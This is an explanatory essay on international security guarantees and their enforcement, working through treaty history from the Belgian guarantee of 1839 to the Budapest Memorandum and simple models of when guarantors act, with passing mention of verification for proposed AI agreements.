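# Security guarantees that depend on enforcement by others, and when they can be relied on

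## What is a security guarantee that depends on enforcement?

A security guarantee is a promise by one or more states to act if someone attacks a protected state or breaks an agreement. The states that make the promise are the guarantors, the state they mean to protect is the beneficiary, and the state that attacks or cheats is the violator. Guarantors give up little by signing. The promise's value to the beneficiary depends on what they do later, when acting may mean lost trade, higher military spending or soldiers killed in another state's dispute. Governments are negotiating such guarantees for Ukraine, and proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence raise the same difficulty, since someone would have to act against a state that broke the rules.

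### Guarantees, assurances and related promises

Diplomats use the term "security guarantee" loosely, and *"Security Guarantees" for Ukraine* (Public International Law & Policy Group, 2025) found no universally accepted definition of it. In the strict sense, a guarantee includes a duty to respond. In the 1830s, for example, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the neutrality of Belgium, which promised them no military help in return.

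An assurance is weaker than a guarantee. A state that gives one promises to respect another state's security, or to consult about threats to it, but takes on no duty to defend it. The usual example is the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders as Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory. Ukraine had asked for guarantees. According to *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, Washington refused because the word implied a commitment to use military force. American officials told the Ukrainians that the United States would react to a Russian breach, but without sending troops. A speaker at a discussion held by Brookings (2014), a Washington research institute, also said that NATO members, Japan and South Korea have guarantees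 from the United States, whereas Ukraine had assurances.

The wording still left room for misunderstanding, because the equally authentic Russian and Ukrainian texts of the memorandum use the ordinary word for "guarantees". *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* explains that American officials had earlier read a statement into the negotiating record that this word was to carry only the weaker meaning of the English "assurances". The weaker promise still had some use. A former Ukrainian diplomat, writing on Lawfare, credits consultations under the memorandum with helping to settle a dispute with Russia over Tuzla Island in 2003.

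An alliance is a standing agreement between states to help one another in war, usually against an outside attacker. In NATO, the best-known example, members have exchanged guarantees, so each is both guarantor and beneficiary. Collective security is more ambitious because all members promise to oppose an attack by any state, including a fellow member. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, was based on this principle. Allies usually have a good idea whom they may have to fight, so they can plan and station troops accordingly. Members of a collective security system, however, may find that the violator is a trading partner, or a friend they were counting on against someone else.

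The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* defines arms-control agreements as mutual agreements to restrain arming. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Governments sign such treaties for mixed reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that disarmament, stability and the pursuit of military advantage all played a part in the Nixon administration's handling of the 1972 treaty. The treaty had no outside guarantor. Each superpower could respond to a violation by building more defences or missiles of its own.

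### Agreements that parties can enforce themselves

In reciprocal enforcement, a party punishes a violation by ceasing to comply itself. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) illustrates this with spy satellites. Two rivals may leave each other's satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it shoots one down. No third state has to act. Treaty law allows a similar response. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (reprinted by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization), a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. This is harder when a treaty has more parties, because the others must agree unanimously to suspend or end it together.

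Reciprocal enforcement works only if the parties care enough about the future. Suppose two states each gain 3 units a year while both comply. A state that cheats gains 5 in the first year, after which the agreement collapses and each gets 1 a year from then on. If a government values a unit of gain next year at a fraction *d* of a unit now, complying for ever is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when *d* is 0.5 or more. A government that expects to fall within months, or to dominate its rival soon, may well have a *d* below 0.5.

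Political scientists call this concern for later dealings the "shadow of the future". It makes agreements easier to enforce, but Fearon showed that it can also make them harder to reach. States that expect to live under an agreement for a long time have more to gain from favourable terms, so they may hold out longer before signing.

Often, though, states cannot punish a violator by ceasing to comply themselves. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, describes two such cases, drawing on the legal scholar Andrew Guzman. In the first, the injured states cannot shut the violator out of the benefits of the agreement. In the second, they cannot sensibly suspend their own compliance. For example, no government could credibly threaten to mistreat its own citizens because another government had mistreated its people. The second case also arises in arms control. The United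 States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, observes that it would not respond to Russian violations of the biological weapons ban by rebuilding that arsenal.

Unequal power has the same effect. A small state gains very little from the right to invade a large neighbour that has just invaded it. It needs other states to make sacrifices on its behalf, and that is when a guarantee matters.

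States have an incentive to leave enforcement to others, because those that impose sanctions or send troops bear the material burden, while every state that relies on the rule benefits, including those that stayed out. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma. He adds that enforcers also face a political risk, because other governments may see the punishment as self-interested aggression with a legal excuse. A guarantor may still have reason to act if letting the violation stand would harm it more than enforcement would.

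Outside enforcement does not always help parties that could manage without it. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite evidence from studies of private contracts that coercive sanctions can weaken the parties' own willingness to keep a bargain, and they suggest the same may happen between states. This is a reason to prefer reciprocal enforcement where it works, but reciprocal enforcement does not help a beneficiary that cannot punish the violator.

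### Four steps from violation to punishment

If a state breaks an agreement that others have promised to uphold, someone must detect the violation, and the guarantors must judge it to be a breach, decide to act, and respond strongly enough to hurt the violator. If any of these steps fails, the violator goes unpunished.

Violations are much harder to detect when engineers work in a closed building than when tanks cross a border. Coe and Vaynman (2020), two political scientists, argue that the need for monitoring is the main reason arms control is so rare, because a state must reveal enough to prove that it is complying without endangering its own security. An article in War on the Rocks, a journal of security policy, gives the same warning about checks on AI agreements.

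Even when the facts are known, governments can disagree about whether they show a violation. The biological weapons ban permits defensive work and forbids offensive work, and Roberts calls the line between them murky. Violators can also dispute whether an obligation applies. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in *'As Long as it Takes'*, recalls that Vladimir Putin answered complaints about Crimea in 2014 by saying that the change of government in Kyiv had produced a new state, to which Russia had signed no obligations. Some doubts about evidence are sincere, but Roberts suspects that governments sometimes dispute the evidence because it is more convenient than joining in a punishment.

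States can agree that a breach has occurred without agreeing on who will bear the burden of responding. Roberts noticed that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. Neither group felt much threatened by the other region's problem. Even nearby guarantors may fail to act, as those of the Locarno treaty did when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936.

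Finally, the response must leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), an early study for the RAND Corporation, distinguished measures that only restore the military situation from measures that go further. Restoration alone deters poorly because a state that expects only to return to its starting point may as well try cheating, since it comes out ahead whenever the others fail to notice or respond. Iklé described the cheat's outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even" (quoted in Roberts).

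Some invented probabilities show how quickly the chance of punishment shrinks. Say that guarantors have a 0.9 chance of detecting a violation. If they detect it, there is a 0.8 chance that they judge it a breach. If they do, there is a 0.6 chance that they decide to act, and if they act, a 0.7 chance that the response is strong enough. The chance of effective punishment is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.302,

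or about 30%. Each step looks more likely than not, yet the violator escapes effective punishment seven times in ten. Because each figure assumes success at the steps before it, the multiplication holds even if the steps influence one another.

The table gives the overall chance after an improvement at one step, with the other three unchanged.

| Step | Chance at the start | Overall chance if this step rises by 0.1 | Overall chance if this step becomes certain |
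|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detecting the violation | 0.9 | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Judging it a breach | 0.8 | 34.0% | 37.8% |
| Deciding to act | 0.6 | 35.3% | 50.4% |
| Responding strongly enough | 0.7 | 34.6% | 43.2% |

Improving the decision to act offers the largest gain, because it is the weakest step. Raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.7 multiplies the total by about 1.17, while raising a probability of 0.9 to 1 multiplies it by only 1.11. Making the decision to act certain would add twenty percentage points to the total, compared with just over three for perfect detection.

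In practice, improving one step usually affects others. Better verification, meaning the checks by which parties learn whether others are complying, may also produce evidence that is harder to dispute. If it made detection certain and also raised the chance of a judgement of breach to 0.9 and of a decision to act to 0.65, the total would reach 41%. Strengthening one step can also weaken another. If the guarantors commit themselves to a much harsher response, the final chance might rise from 0.7 to 0.9, but if they fear the consequences for themselves, the chance that they act at all might drop from 0.6 to 0.4. The total would then fall to 26%. A severe penalty can therefore protect a beneficiary less than a moderate one that guarantors are more willing to impose.

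### What the violator believes

A state considering an attack has to estimate the chance of punishment, and deterrence depends on that estimate. A guarantee's credibility is how likely a potential violator thinks the guarantors are to respond effectively. Iklé argued that in arms control, the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains.

Let *G* be the violator's gain, which it keeps even if punished, *L* its loss from effective punishment, and *p* the chance of punishment as the violator sees it. A violator that cares only about the average outcome holds back if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If *p* is 30%, the loss has to be more than about 3.3 times the gain. If the violator thinks the guarantors are only half as likely to decide to act, at 0.3 instead of 0.6, *p* falls to 15% and the loss has to be more than about 6.7 times the gain, even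 if the guarantors are as resolute as before. Guarantors who would never fight can also deter an attack for as long as the other side believes that they would.

A violator can also try to change the odds of enforcement. Iklé warned that a state will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Putin tried to discourage a reaction in February 2022, when he threatened unprecedented consequences for anyone who stood in Russia's way. NATO governments had given Ukraine no guarantee, but Freedman sees that threat's influence in how quickly they dismissed Ukraine's request for a no-fly zone.

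Freedman attributes the credibility of NATO's guarantee less to the treaty's language than to what the members do in peacetime. They maintain an integrated command, train together and move forces to exposed members such as the Baltic states. A rival can observe all of this, but it still has to guess whether the allies would go to war. Freedman writes that nobody knows what would happen in a true test, only that Moscow would be taking a big risk if it tried to find out.

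A long peace is much weaker evidence than it seems that a guarantor would keep its promise to fight. Suppose an observer thinks the guarantor is equally likely to fight or to be bluffing. If the neighbour never wanted to attack, peace was certain in either case, and after twenty years the observer should still think the chances equal. If the neighbour did want to attack and the guarantee deterred it, the peace is evidence that the neighbour believed the promise, but not direct evidence that the promise was true. The guarantees that are tested aren't a representative sample either, because a violator is more likely to challenge the ones it already thinks are weak.

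## What do guarantors actually promise to do?

A state that relies on a guarantee needs to know who must act, on what trigger, by what means, and who decides. Treaties differ widely on all four points. The table compares five texts, from the guarantee of Belgium in 1839 to the Budapest Memorandum of 1994.

| Text | Who must act | Trigger | Means | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1839 | Five powers, without saying whether together or singly | A breach of the guaranteed articles | Not stated | Not stated |
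| Luxembourg, 1867 | Seven powers, under a "collective guarantee" | A breach of its neutrality | Not stated | Not stated |
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | Each ally | An armed attack on an ally within a defined area | Whatever the ally thinks necessary, which may include force | Each ally, under its own constitution |
| Cyprus, 1960 | Britain, Greece and Turkey must consult, and each may then act alone | A breach of the treaty | "Representations or measures", then undefined "action" | The three together, or each one if joint action is impossible |
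| Budapest, 1994 | The signatories must consult | A question about the commitments | Consultation, and in some cases an appeal to the UN Security Council | Not stated |

### Belgium, Luxembourg and the word "collective"

After Belgium broke away from the Dutch kingdom in 1830, Britain, Austria, France, Prussia and Russia settled its status in treaties of 1831 and 1839. *Germany and the Neutrality of Belgium*, a 1914 comment in the American Journal of International Law, quotes the treaties. Article VII made Belgium "an independent and perpetually neutral state", and the five powers guaranteed that status. In return, Belgium gave up the option of protecting itself by joining an alliance. The treaties did not specify what a guarantor had to do after an invasion, or whether it had to act if the others stayed out.

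Luxembourg received its guarantee in 1867, during a quarrel between France and Prussia. Napoleon III had tried to buy the duchy from the Dutch king, who ruled it, while Prussian troops still held the fortress there. Prussia agreed to withdraw them if the European powers guaranteed the duchy's neutrality. Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, at first offered only a promise to respect that neutrality. At Prussia's request, a conference in London added a sentence placing Luxembourg's neutrality under "the collective guarantee" of all the signatories except Belgium.

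Two days after the signing, the prime minister, Lord Derby, told the House of Lords that the treaty gave Britain no "special and separate duty" to enforce it (Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates). On 4 July he explained more fully how a several guarantee differs from a collective, or joint, one (Hansard). A several guarantee obliges each guarantor to do its utmost, whatever the others do. Under a collective guarantee, the guarantors must respond together, and if they disagree, none of them has to fight.

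Derby's best evidence was a pair of treaties about the Ottoman Empire. In March 1856, seven powers promised to respect Turkish independence and guaranteed that promise "in common". About two weeks later, Britain, France and Austria signed another treaty in which they guaranteed the same thing "jointly and severally" and agreed to treat any breach as a cause of war. Derby argued that the three would not have needed the second treaty if the first had already bound each power separately. He also asked whether a several guarantee of Luxembourg would require Britain to fight both France and Prussia if they marched in to fight each other. If Russia and Austria held back, he asked, would Britain have to act alone, with an army too small for the task?

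The conference minutes, which Derby read aloud, also contained evidence against him, since the Prussian ambassador had said he wanted Luxembourg to have the same guarantee as Belgium. Derby held that the Belgian guarantee was several, but the clauses quoted in the 1914 comment contain neither that word nor an equivalent. The five powers also had not behaved as if each had to act. When Belgium asked in 1832 for help to obtain land they had assigned to it, Britain and France used force, while Austria, Prussia and Russia declined.

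Derby's critics thought his reading made the new guarantee worthless. Lord Houghton pointed out that the only states likely to invade Luxembourg had signed the treaty themselves. If a breach by one of them released the others, the duty to help would disappear as soon as Luxembourg needed it. The Spectator's *The "Collective Guarantee"* observed that Britain would then have to defend Luxembourg only against outsiders such as the emperor of China, who could not realistically invade it. The article also warned that "waste-paper treaties" would lull weak states into false security. Earl Russell, a former prime minister, accepted Derby's technical reading but thought a moral obligation remained. He said people in Prussia were already saying it was no use signing treaties with England.

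The Duke of Argyll took a position between these two. He thought that if one signatory broke the treaty and the others jointly called on Britain to act, Britain would have a legal duty to join them. Stanley had come close to this view in the Commons in June. According to Hansard, he called the guarantee a case of "limited liability", under which Britain was bound in honour to act with the others but did not have to make up for them if they stayed out. Derby left Britain freer still, since he held that if one signatory broke the treaty, each of the others had "a case of discretion".

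Whether Britain has a duty to defend Luxembourg can depend on how the guarantee is read. Seven powers guaranteed Luxembourg, so if one invades, Britain has five remaining partners. Suppose, for illustration, that each independently has a 0.8 probability of being willing to act. On Argyll's reading, Britain has a duty only if all five are willing, and the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. On Derby's reading, the chance is zero, because the duty requires unity among all the guarantors, including the invader. Under a several guarantee, Britain's duty is certain. Guarantors may act without a duty, but the beneficiary is then relying on their interests rather than their promise.

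Stanley signed the guarantee despite his doubts because he believed that refusing would break up the conference and leave the French and Prussian armies face to face. The guarantee was weak and did little to protect Luxembourg, but it helped keep the peace in Europe by letting Prussia withdraw its garrison without humiliation.

### Britain's choices in 1870 and 1914

When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, the British government thought the 1839 guarantee of Belgium was not enough, so it signed a new treaty with each side, promising to help defend Belgium against whichever of them invaded. Unlike the 1839 treaty, these agreements named the possible violators and committed Britain to use force. They were also temporary. The Prussian treaty, as published in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, was to lapse twelve months after the peace, and Belgium would then depend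 on the 1839 guarantee again. The prime minister, William Gladstone, told the Commons that he did not believe a guarantee bound every party regardless of its position when the time came to act.

In August 1914, German troops entered Luxembourg and then Belgium. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had asked for an examination of the 1867 guarantee. *A Popular History of The Great War* quotes his conclusion that, because the guarantee was collective, the violation of Luxembourg "entailed no obligation upon us". Derby's reading had become government policy. But Britain demanded that Germany withdraw from Belgium, and went to war when Germany refused.

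Britain's obligation was clearer under the several guarantee of Belgium than under the collective guarantee of Luxembourg, but its interest in Belgium was also stronger, because Belgium has a coast facing England and Luxembourg is landlocked. Comparing the two cases therefore can't show whether the obligation or the interest mattered more. In his speech to the Commons on 3 August, recorded in Hansard (1914), Grey did not claim that the treaty of 1839 left Britain no choice. He quoted Gladstone's doubts and then argued that British honour and interests were at least as strong as in 1870. Barker, Davis and colleagues (1914), Oxford historians making the British case for a war that had already begun, took a stricter view of the treaty in *Why We Are At War*. They argued that Belgium could expect the utmost assistance from every guarantor.

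The treaties left little room for argument about whether Germany had broken them. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to his parliament on 4 August that occupying Luxembourg and entering Belgium were contrary to international law, but he justified both by military necessity. In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Germany, France, Belgium, Britain and Italy avoided the old ambiguity by promising to guarantee its terms "collectively and severally", according to the text in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*.

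### Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each ally must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so it can choose its own means. Each ally is individually obliged to help and cannot excuse itself because another has stayed out.

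In the Brussels Treaty of 1948, a year before the North Atlantic Treaty, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg made a stricter promise to give a victim of attack "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". American senators would not accept a commitment that seemed to take the decision for war away from Congress. Article 11 of the North Atlantic Treaty therefore says that members will carry out its provisions "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". Stanley had made a similar point in 1867, when he told the Commons that it had the final say on whether Britain would fight because it could refuse to fund a war.

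Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty leaves each ally to judge what action is necessary to assist a member under attack. An ally might honestly decide that it could help most with money, intelligence or air defences, but it could hardly do nothing during an invasion and still claim to be assisting the victim. Many responses fall between those cases, and other governments would find it difficult to prove that an ally had chosen one in bad faith. When NATO first invoked Article 5, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the allies' early measures included sharing intelligence, opening their airspace and sending radar aircraft to patrol over the United States.

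The treaty is more exact about which attacks trigger the guarantee. Article 6 limits them to a defined area, which includes islands only if they lie north of the Tropic of Cancer. Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory, therefore created no duty under Article 5 for Britain's NATO allies.

Article 5 promises less than its strong reputation suggests. This supports Freedman's view that its credibility comes more from what the allies do in peacetime than from its wording.

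### A right to act alone in Cyprus

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960. Many in its Greek majority wanted union with Greece, which the Turkish minority feared. In the Treaty of Guarantee, the new republic promised not to unite with another state, and the treaty prohibited activity that would promote partition. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence, its territory and the basic articles of its constitution.

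Article IV required the three guarantors to consult about a response to any breach. If joint action proved impossible, each reserved the right to act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" created by the treaty. The article did not oblige any guarantor to act alone, the kind of duty that had worried British ministers in 1867.

In July 1974, Greek officers commanding the Cypriot National Guard overthrew President Makarios with the support of the military government in Athens. Greece, a guarantor, had thus helped to break the agreement it was supposed to uphold. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action, but Britain declined, although it had bases on the island. Turkey invoked Article IV and landed troops on 20 July.

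Lawyers still disagree about whether "action" includes military force. The Greek Cypriot side argues that it cannot, because the United Nations Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. The Turkish side answers that a right limited to protests would have been useless against a coup that another guarantor supported. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention on the day of the landing.

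The words "sole aim" are harder for Turkey to explain. The president installed by the coup resigned within days, but in mid-August Turkish forces advanced again and took more than a third of the island. This led to the kind of partition the treaty was meant to prevent, though Turkey could argue that the constitution of 1960 had broken down a decade earlier and that Turkish Cypriots needed protection.

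In 1976 a House of Commons committee criticised Britain's inaction, concluding that it had had a legal right, a moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene. But Britain's only clear duty under Article IV was to consult.

### The Budapest Memorandum

In 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia mostly promised Ukraine restraint. They agreed to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. Soldatenko (2025), in *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum*, observes that these commitments largely repeated older ones. The three countries added a promise to consult if a question arose about the commitments.

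Ukraine had sought much more. Under one of its drafts, the signatories would have consulted to help Ukraine and impose sanctions on the state that threatened it. American negotiators were reluctant to imply a commitment to fight, and they also had to consider the Senate, which CISAC doubts would have approved a stronger agreement. Soldatenko adds that Washington prioritized its relations with Moscow, which opposed firm Western commitments in the former Soviet states.

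Russia broke its promises in the Budapest Memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again with its full-scale invasion in 2022. The memorandum required far less of Britain and the United States. They had to respect Ukraine's borders themselves, which they did. The signatories also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council, but that clause refers to aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", so it arguably covered neither attack. Russia could veto a resolution in any case, as it did in March 2014 and February 2022.

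The remaining promise was to consult. Soldatenko reports that Russia ignored the first attempts to hold consultations in 2014. According to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's requests for consultations before and after the 2022 invasion also went unanswered.

CISAC rejects the claim that Britain and the United States broke the Budapest Memorandum by not going to war, since they had never promised to. It also considers the more than $100 billion in American aid over three years consistent with what American officials told Ukraine during the negotiations. Soldatenko objects that Ukraine kept its side of the bargain but did not receive the security it was meant to get in return. Both can be right, because a state can keep a promise that is too weak to protect anyone. If Zelenskyy's account is accurate, the failure to hold consultations is a more serious charge against Britain and the United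 States than their refusal to fight, though both were in regular contact with Ukraine by other means. Ukraine's later bilateral agreements, which RUSI's *From Budapest Memorandum to Ukraine Compact* examines, at least require consultations within 24 hours.

Lawyers also dispute whether the memorandum is legally binding. According to Soldatenko, Robert Lawless, a law professor at West Point, sees it as a collection of one-sided commitments, not an agreement. Soldatenko replies that the Ukrainian text says, as treaties do, that it enters into force on signature. Ukraine's parliament had also insisted on guarantees in a legal document before it would accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Soldatenko suspects that the nuclear powers deliberately kept the memorandum's status unclear so that Ukraine's parliament could treat it as binding and they could later deny that it was. The ambiguity made agreement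 easier in 1994 but weakened Ukraine's claim twenty years later.

### Why democracies limit their promises

Governments make many vague promises to allies, even though a firm promise should deter an attacker better. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) attributes this partly to domestic politics. Voters may punish a leader who breaks a promise to an ally, but they may also punish one who takes them into an unpopular war. A democratic leader who foresees this has reason to promise only what the country is likely to do.

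In a study of 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003, 171 (32%) required members to consult in a crisis but not to help one another fight. The study left out agreements that contained only a promise not to attack. Another 260 alliances included a duty of defence, and 116 of those limited it to certain circumstances, such as an attack by a named enemy or in a particular region. The United States, for example, limited its military obligations under the Southeast Asian defence treaty to communist aggression, so it did not have to help Pakistan against India.

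Chiba and colleagues estimated how the share of democracies among an alliance's founding members affected its terms, allowing for the similarity of the members' interests, the number of members, the level of threat and whether a member was already at war. With these other factors held at their averages, an alliance without democracies had a 0.20 chance of requiring only consultation. The chance rose to 0.35 if half the members were democracies and 0.55 if all of them were.

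Governments decide whether to form an alliance before they design one, which might distort the comparison. To check, the researchers added 5,360 randomly chosen groups of states that had not formed an alliance, and the finding held. The evidence about limits on defence pacts was weaker. Pacts made entirely by democracies were more likely to contain limits than pacts with no democratic members, but the data showed no clear difference between all-democratic and half-democratic pacts.

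The study acknowledges another weakness. It had evidence of the final treaties but generally not of what each government had asked for in the negotiations, so it infers democracies' preference for caution from the kinds of alliance they joined.

If the inference is right, an unqualified promise from a democracy is especially informative, because its leaders had good reason to avoid making it. The finding also makes broken promises harder to count, because a researcher who expects allies to join every war their partners fight will record betrayals where the treaty required nothing.

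### What wording can and cannot settle

Clear wording can stop a guarantor from using another's inaction as an excuse. It can also establish whether a guarantor may act alone and which attacks trigger the guarantee. In the cases of Belgium, Luxembourg, Cyprus and Ukraine, a signatory later helped to break the agreement. A rule that all signatories must agree on a response gives such a state a veto, but careful drafting can exclude it from the decision.

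The wording of a guarantee cannot give the guarantor an army or make a distant country important to it. A government that wants to stay out of a war can usually use phrases such as "deems necessary" to justify doing so. Governments may also fight without any treaty obligation if they have strong reasons to.

Chiba and colleagues cite the 1912 agreement between Britain and France as a typical consultation pact. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wrote to the French ambassador that talks between their military experts did not commit either government to fight, and that the positions of their fleets were not based on a promise to cooperate in war. By 1914, however, France had concentrated its fleet in the Mediterranean and left its northern coast undefended, trusting in British friendship. On 2 August, two days before Britain entered the war, Grey promised that, if Parliament agreed,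 the British fleet would protect that coast from a German attack.

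## When does it pay a guarantor to act, alone or among several?

Britain promised in August 1914 to protect the French coast, though no treaty required it to. Sixty years later it stayed out of Cyprus, where it had a treaty right to act. Both times ministers had to judge whether acting was worthwhile. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of such decisions. Working through these models with invented figures can show why a sincere promise may go unkept and why ten guarantors may be less likely to respond than two.

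### How likely punishment has to be

The earlier calculation of deterrence let the violator keep its gain even after punishment. Often the guarantors can take some or all of it back, so let *L* now be the violator's net loss from punishment, after subtracting anything it manages to keep. *G* is its gain if nobody punishes it. If *q* is the probability of punishment, a violation brings (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average, while compliance brings nothing. The state does better to comply when

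*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%. A guarantee can therefore deter a violator who expects to go unpunished most of the time. A loss of 60 would lower the threshold to 14%, and a loss of 15 would raise it to 40%.

The decision to act is only one of the four steps to punishment. In the earlier example, there is about a 50% chance that the other three steps all succeed, so the guarantors must be about 50% likely to decide to act for the overall chance of punishment to reach 25%.

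Like the earlier calculation, this one uses only the average result. It also assumes that the violator loses nothing by complying, but some governments attack because they expect their position to get worse. If the violator would lose 5 by complying, the threshold rises from 25% to 37.5%.

### The guarantor's choice

After a violation, the guarantor has a calculation of its own. Let *S* be its stake, meaning the harm it would suffer if the violation stood. *R* is the cost of visibly defaulting on its promise, such as lost trust abroad or anger at home, and *K* is the cost of acting. If a response would undo the violation, the guarantor does better to act when

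*S* + *R* > *K*.

A guarantor with *S* = 12, *R* = 3 and *K* = 10 acts, because it would lose 15 by staying out. If *K* were 16, it would stay out.

Benson points out in *Unpacking Alliances* that theoretical models of defensive alliances usually include a penalty for reneging, but some treaties let a guarantor stay out without breaking its word. Under the Triple Alliance of 1882, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy promised to help one another against unprovoked attacks, and each could decide for itself whether an ally had provoked the attack. A guarantor with such an excuse may face a very small *R*. Even when a guarantor has no excuse, the size of *R* depends on whether other governments hold a default against it, which is a question for historical evidence.

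A promise that was sincere when signed may not be worth keeping later. The violator may have rearmed, raising *K* from 10 to 16, or the guarantor may have lost interest in the region, lowering *S* from 12 to 6. A new government may weigh the same facts differently.

The promise can lose its value even if none of this changes. A guarantor whose cost of acting was 16 from the start would still have good reason to sign, because a promise that prevents an attack saves it a loss of 12 and costs it nothing. But once an attack has happened, the guarantor has to choose between a cost of 16 if it responds and a loss of 15 if it stays out. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes. A violator that can estimate the guarantor's costs may see this before it attacks.

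The rule *S* + *R* > *K* also assumes that a response would succeed. With only an even chance of success, the guarantor with a stake of 12 could expect to save 6. Adding the 3 for default gives 9, which is less than the *K* of 10, so the guarantor would no longer act. The rule also treats a government as a single decision-maker, although a prime minister, a parliament and a general staff may each put different values on *S*, *R* and *K*.

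### Violation by small steps

A violator can exploit the guarantor's rule by taking what it wants in pieces. The guarantor with *S* = 12, *R* = 3 and *K* = 10 would respond if a neighbour seized a whole province. But if the neighbour takes a quarter of the province at a time, each step puts only 3 at stake, while *R* and *K* stay the same. Since 3 + 3 is less than 10, the guarantor ignores each step, and the neighbour ends up with the whole province.

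At the end, the violator holds the whole province. The guarantor has lost 12 in stakes and another 12 through four defaults, to avoid spending 10. Strategists call this salami tactics, because the violator takes one thin slice after another.

A guarantor that foresees the later steps should act at the first. If a response then would end the whole campaign, the guarantor would give up 10 to prevent a loss of 24. Acting would still be worthwhile at the second step, with 18 left to lose, and at the third, with 12, but not at the last, with 6.

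The guarantor does not know whether there will be later steps. The violator will say that each demand is its last, and occasionally that is true. Suppose the guarantor must act now or not at all. If it ignores the first step, it loses 6 for certain and a further 18 if the violator continues to the end. It should act if it thinks the chance of the violator continuing to the end is more than 22%.

That test is easy to meet, but it assumes that a small default harms the guarantor as much as a large one. Voters and allies may hardly notice the loss of a few villages. If *R* shrank in proportion to the step, from 3 to 0.75, the guarantor would have to be at least 56% sure that the violator would continue. It would also have to persuade its partners to accept the full burden of responding to a violation that looks minor.

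A less costly response may work better than foresight. If the guarantor can reverse each step at a cost of 4, responding is worthwhile every time, whatever the violator plans next. The guarantor needs forces or sanctions it can use in small amounts, and the violator must accept the limited response rather than escalate, which could force the guarantor to bear the full cost of 10.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

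A guarantor may want to change these calculations before anyone attacks, by giving up some of its freedom in advance so that staying out becomes the worse choice. An easy way out for the guarantor encourages the violator, even though having more options is normally an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment central to his account of deterrence. In a passage that Benson quotes, he describes the deterring side as "incurring the obligation, and waiting", which leaves the next move to its opponent.

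Schelling's argument depends on the opponent noticing the commitment, believing it and still being able to stop. Two governments that commit themselves to incompatible positions may both be unable to retreat.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can show they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, as when a leader makes a public pledge that voters would punish her for breaking. Or they can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops.

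Tying hands raises *R*. The guarantor with *S* = 12, *R* = 3 and *K* = 16 would stay out. If a public pledge raises *R* to 5, the guarantor would lose 17 by staying out, which is more than *K*, so it would act. It loses nothing by pledging if the pledge deters the violator, but if deterrence fails, it has committed itself to a war it would otherwise have avoided.

Money already spent does not affect the later choice between *S* + *R* and *K*, because the guarantor cannot get it back either way. Sinking costs works by showing the violator what kind of guarantor it faces. Suppose *K* is 10 and *R* is 3, but the violator doesn't know whether the guarantor's stake is 12 or 6. With a stake of 12, the guarantor would respond to an attack at a cost of 10, so it would spend up to 10 to prevent a certain attack. With a stake of 6, it would default and lose 9, so it would spend only up to 9. Spending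 9.5 in advance therefore makes sense only for the guarantor that would fight.

Spending 2 would not distinguish the two kinds of guarantor, because both would spend that much to prevent an attack. In this example, a sunk cost must be almost as large as the cost of acting to be convincing. A small deployment may still help if it has another effect. A tripwire force, for example, makes it harder for the guarantor to stay out.

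In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) treats military mobilisation as both kinds at once, because a government has to pay for it whatever happens but it also improves the government's chance of winning a war. With both effects included, bluffing becomes possible. Visible preparations are therefore more ambiguous evidence than in Fearon's models, though they may still make a response more likely. For example, if troops already in place reduce *K* from 16 to 14, a guarantor that would lose 15 by staying out now has reason to act.

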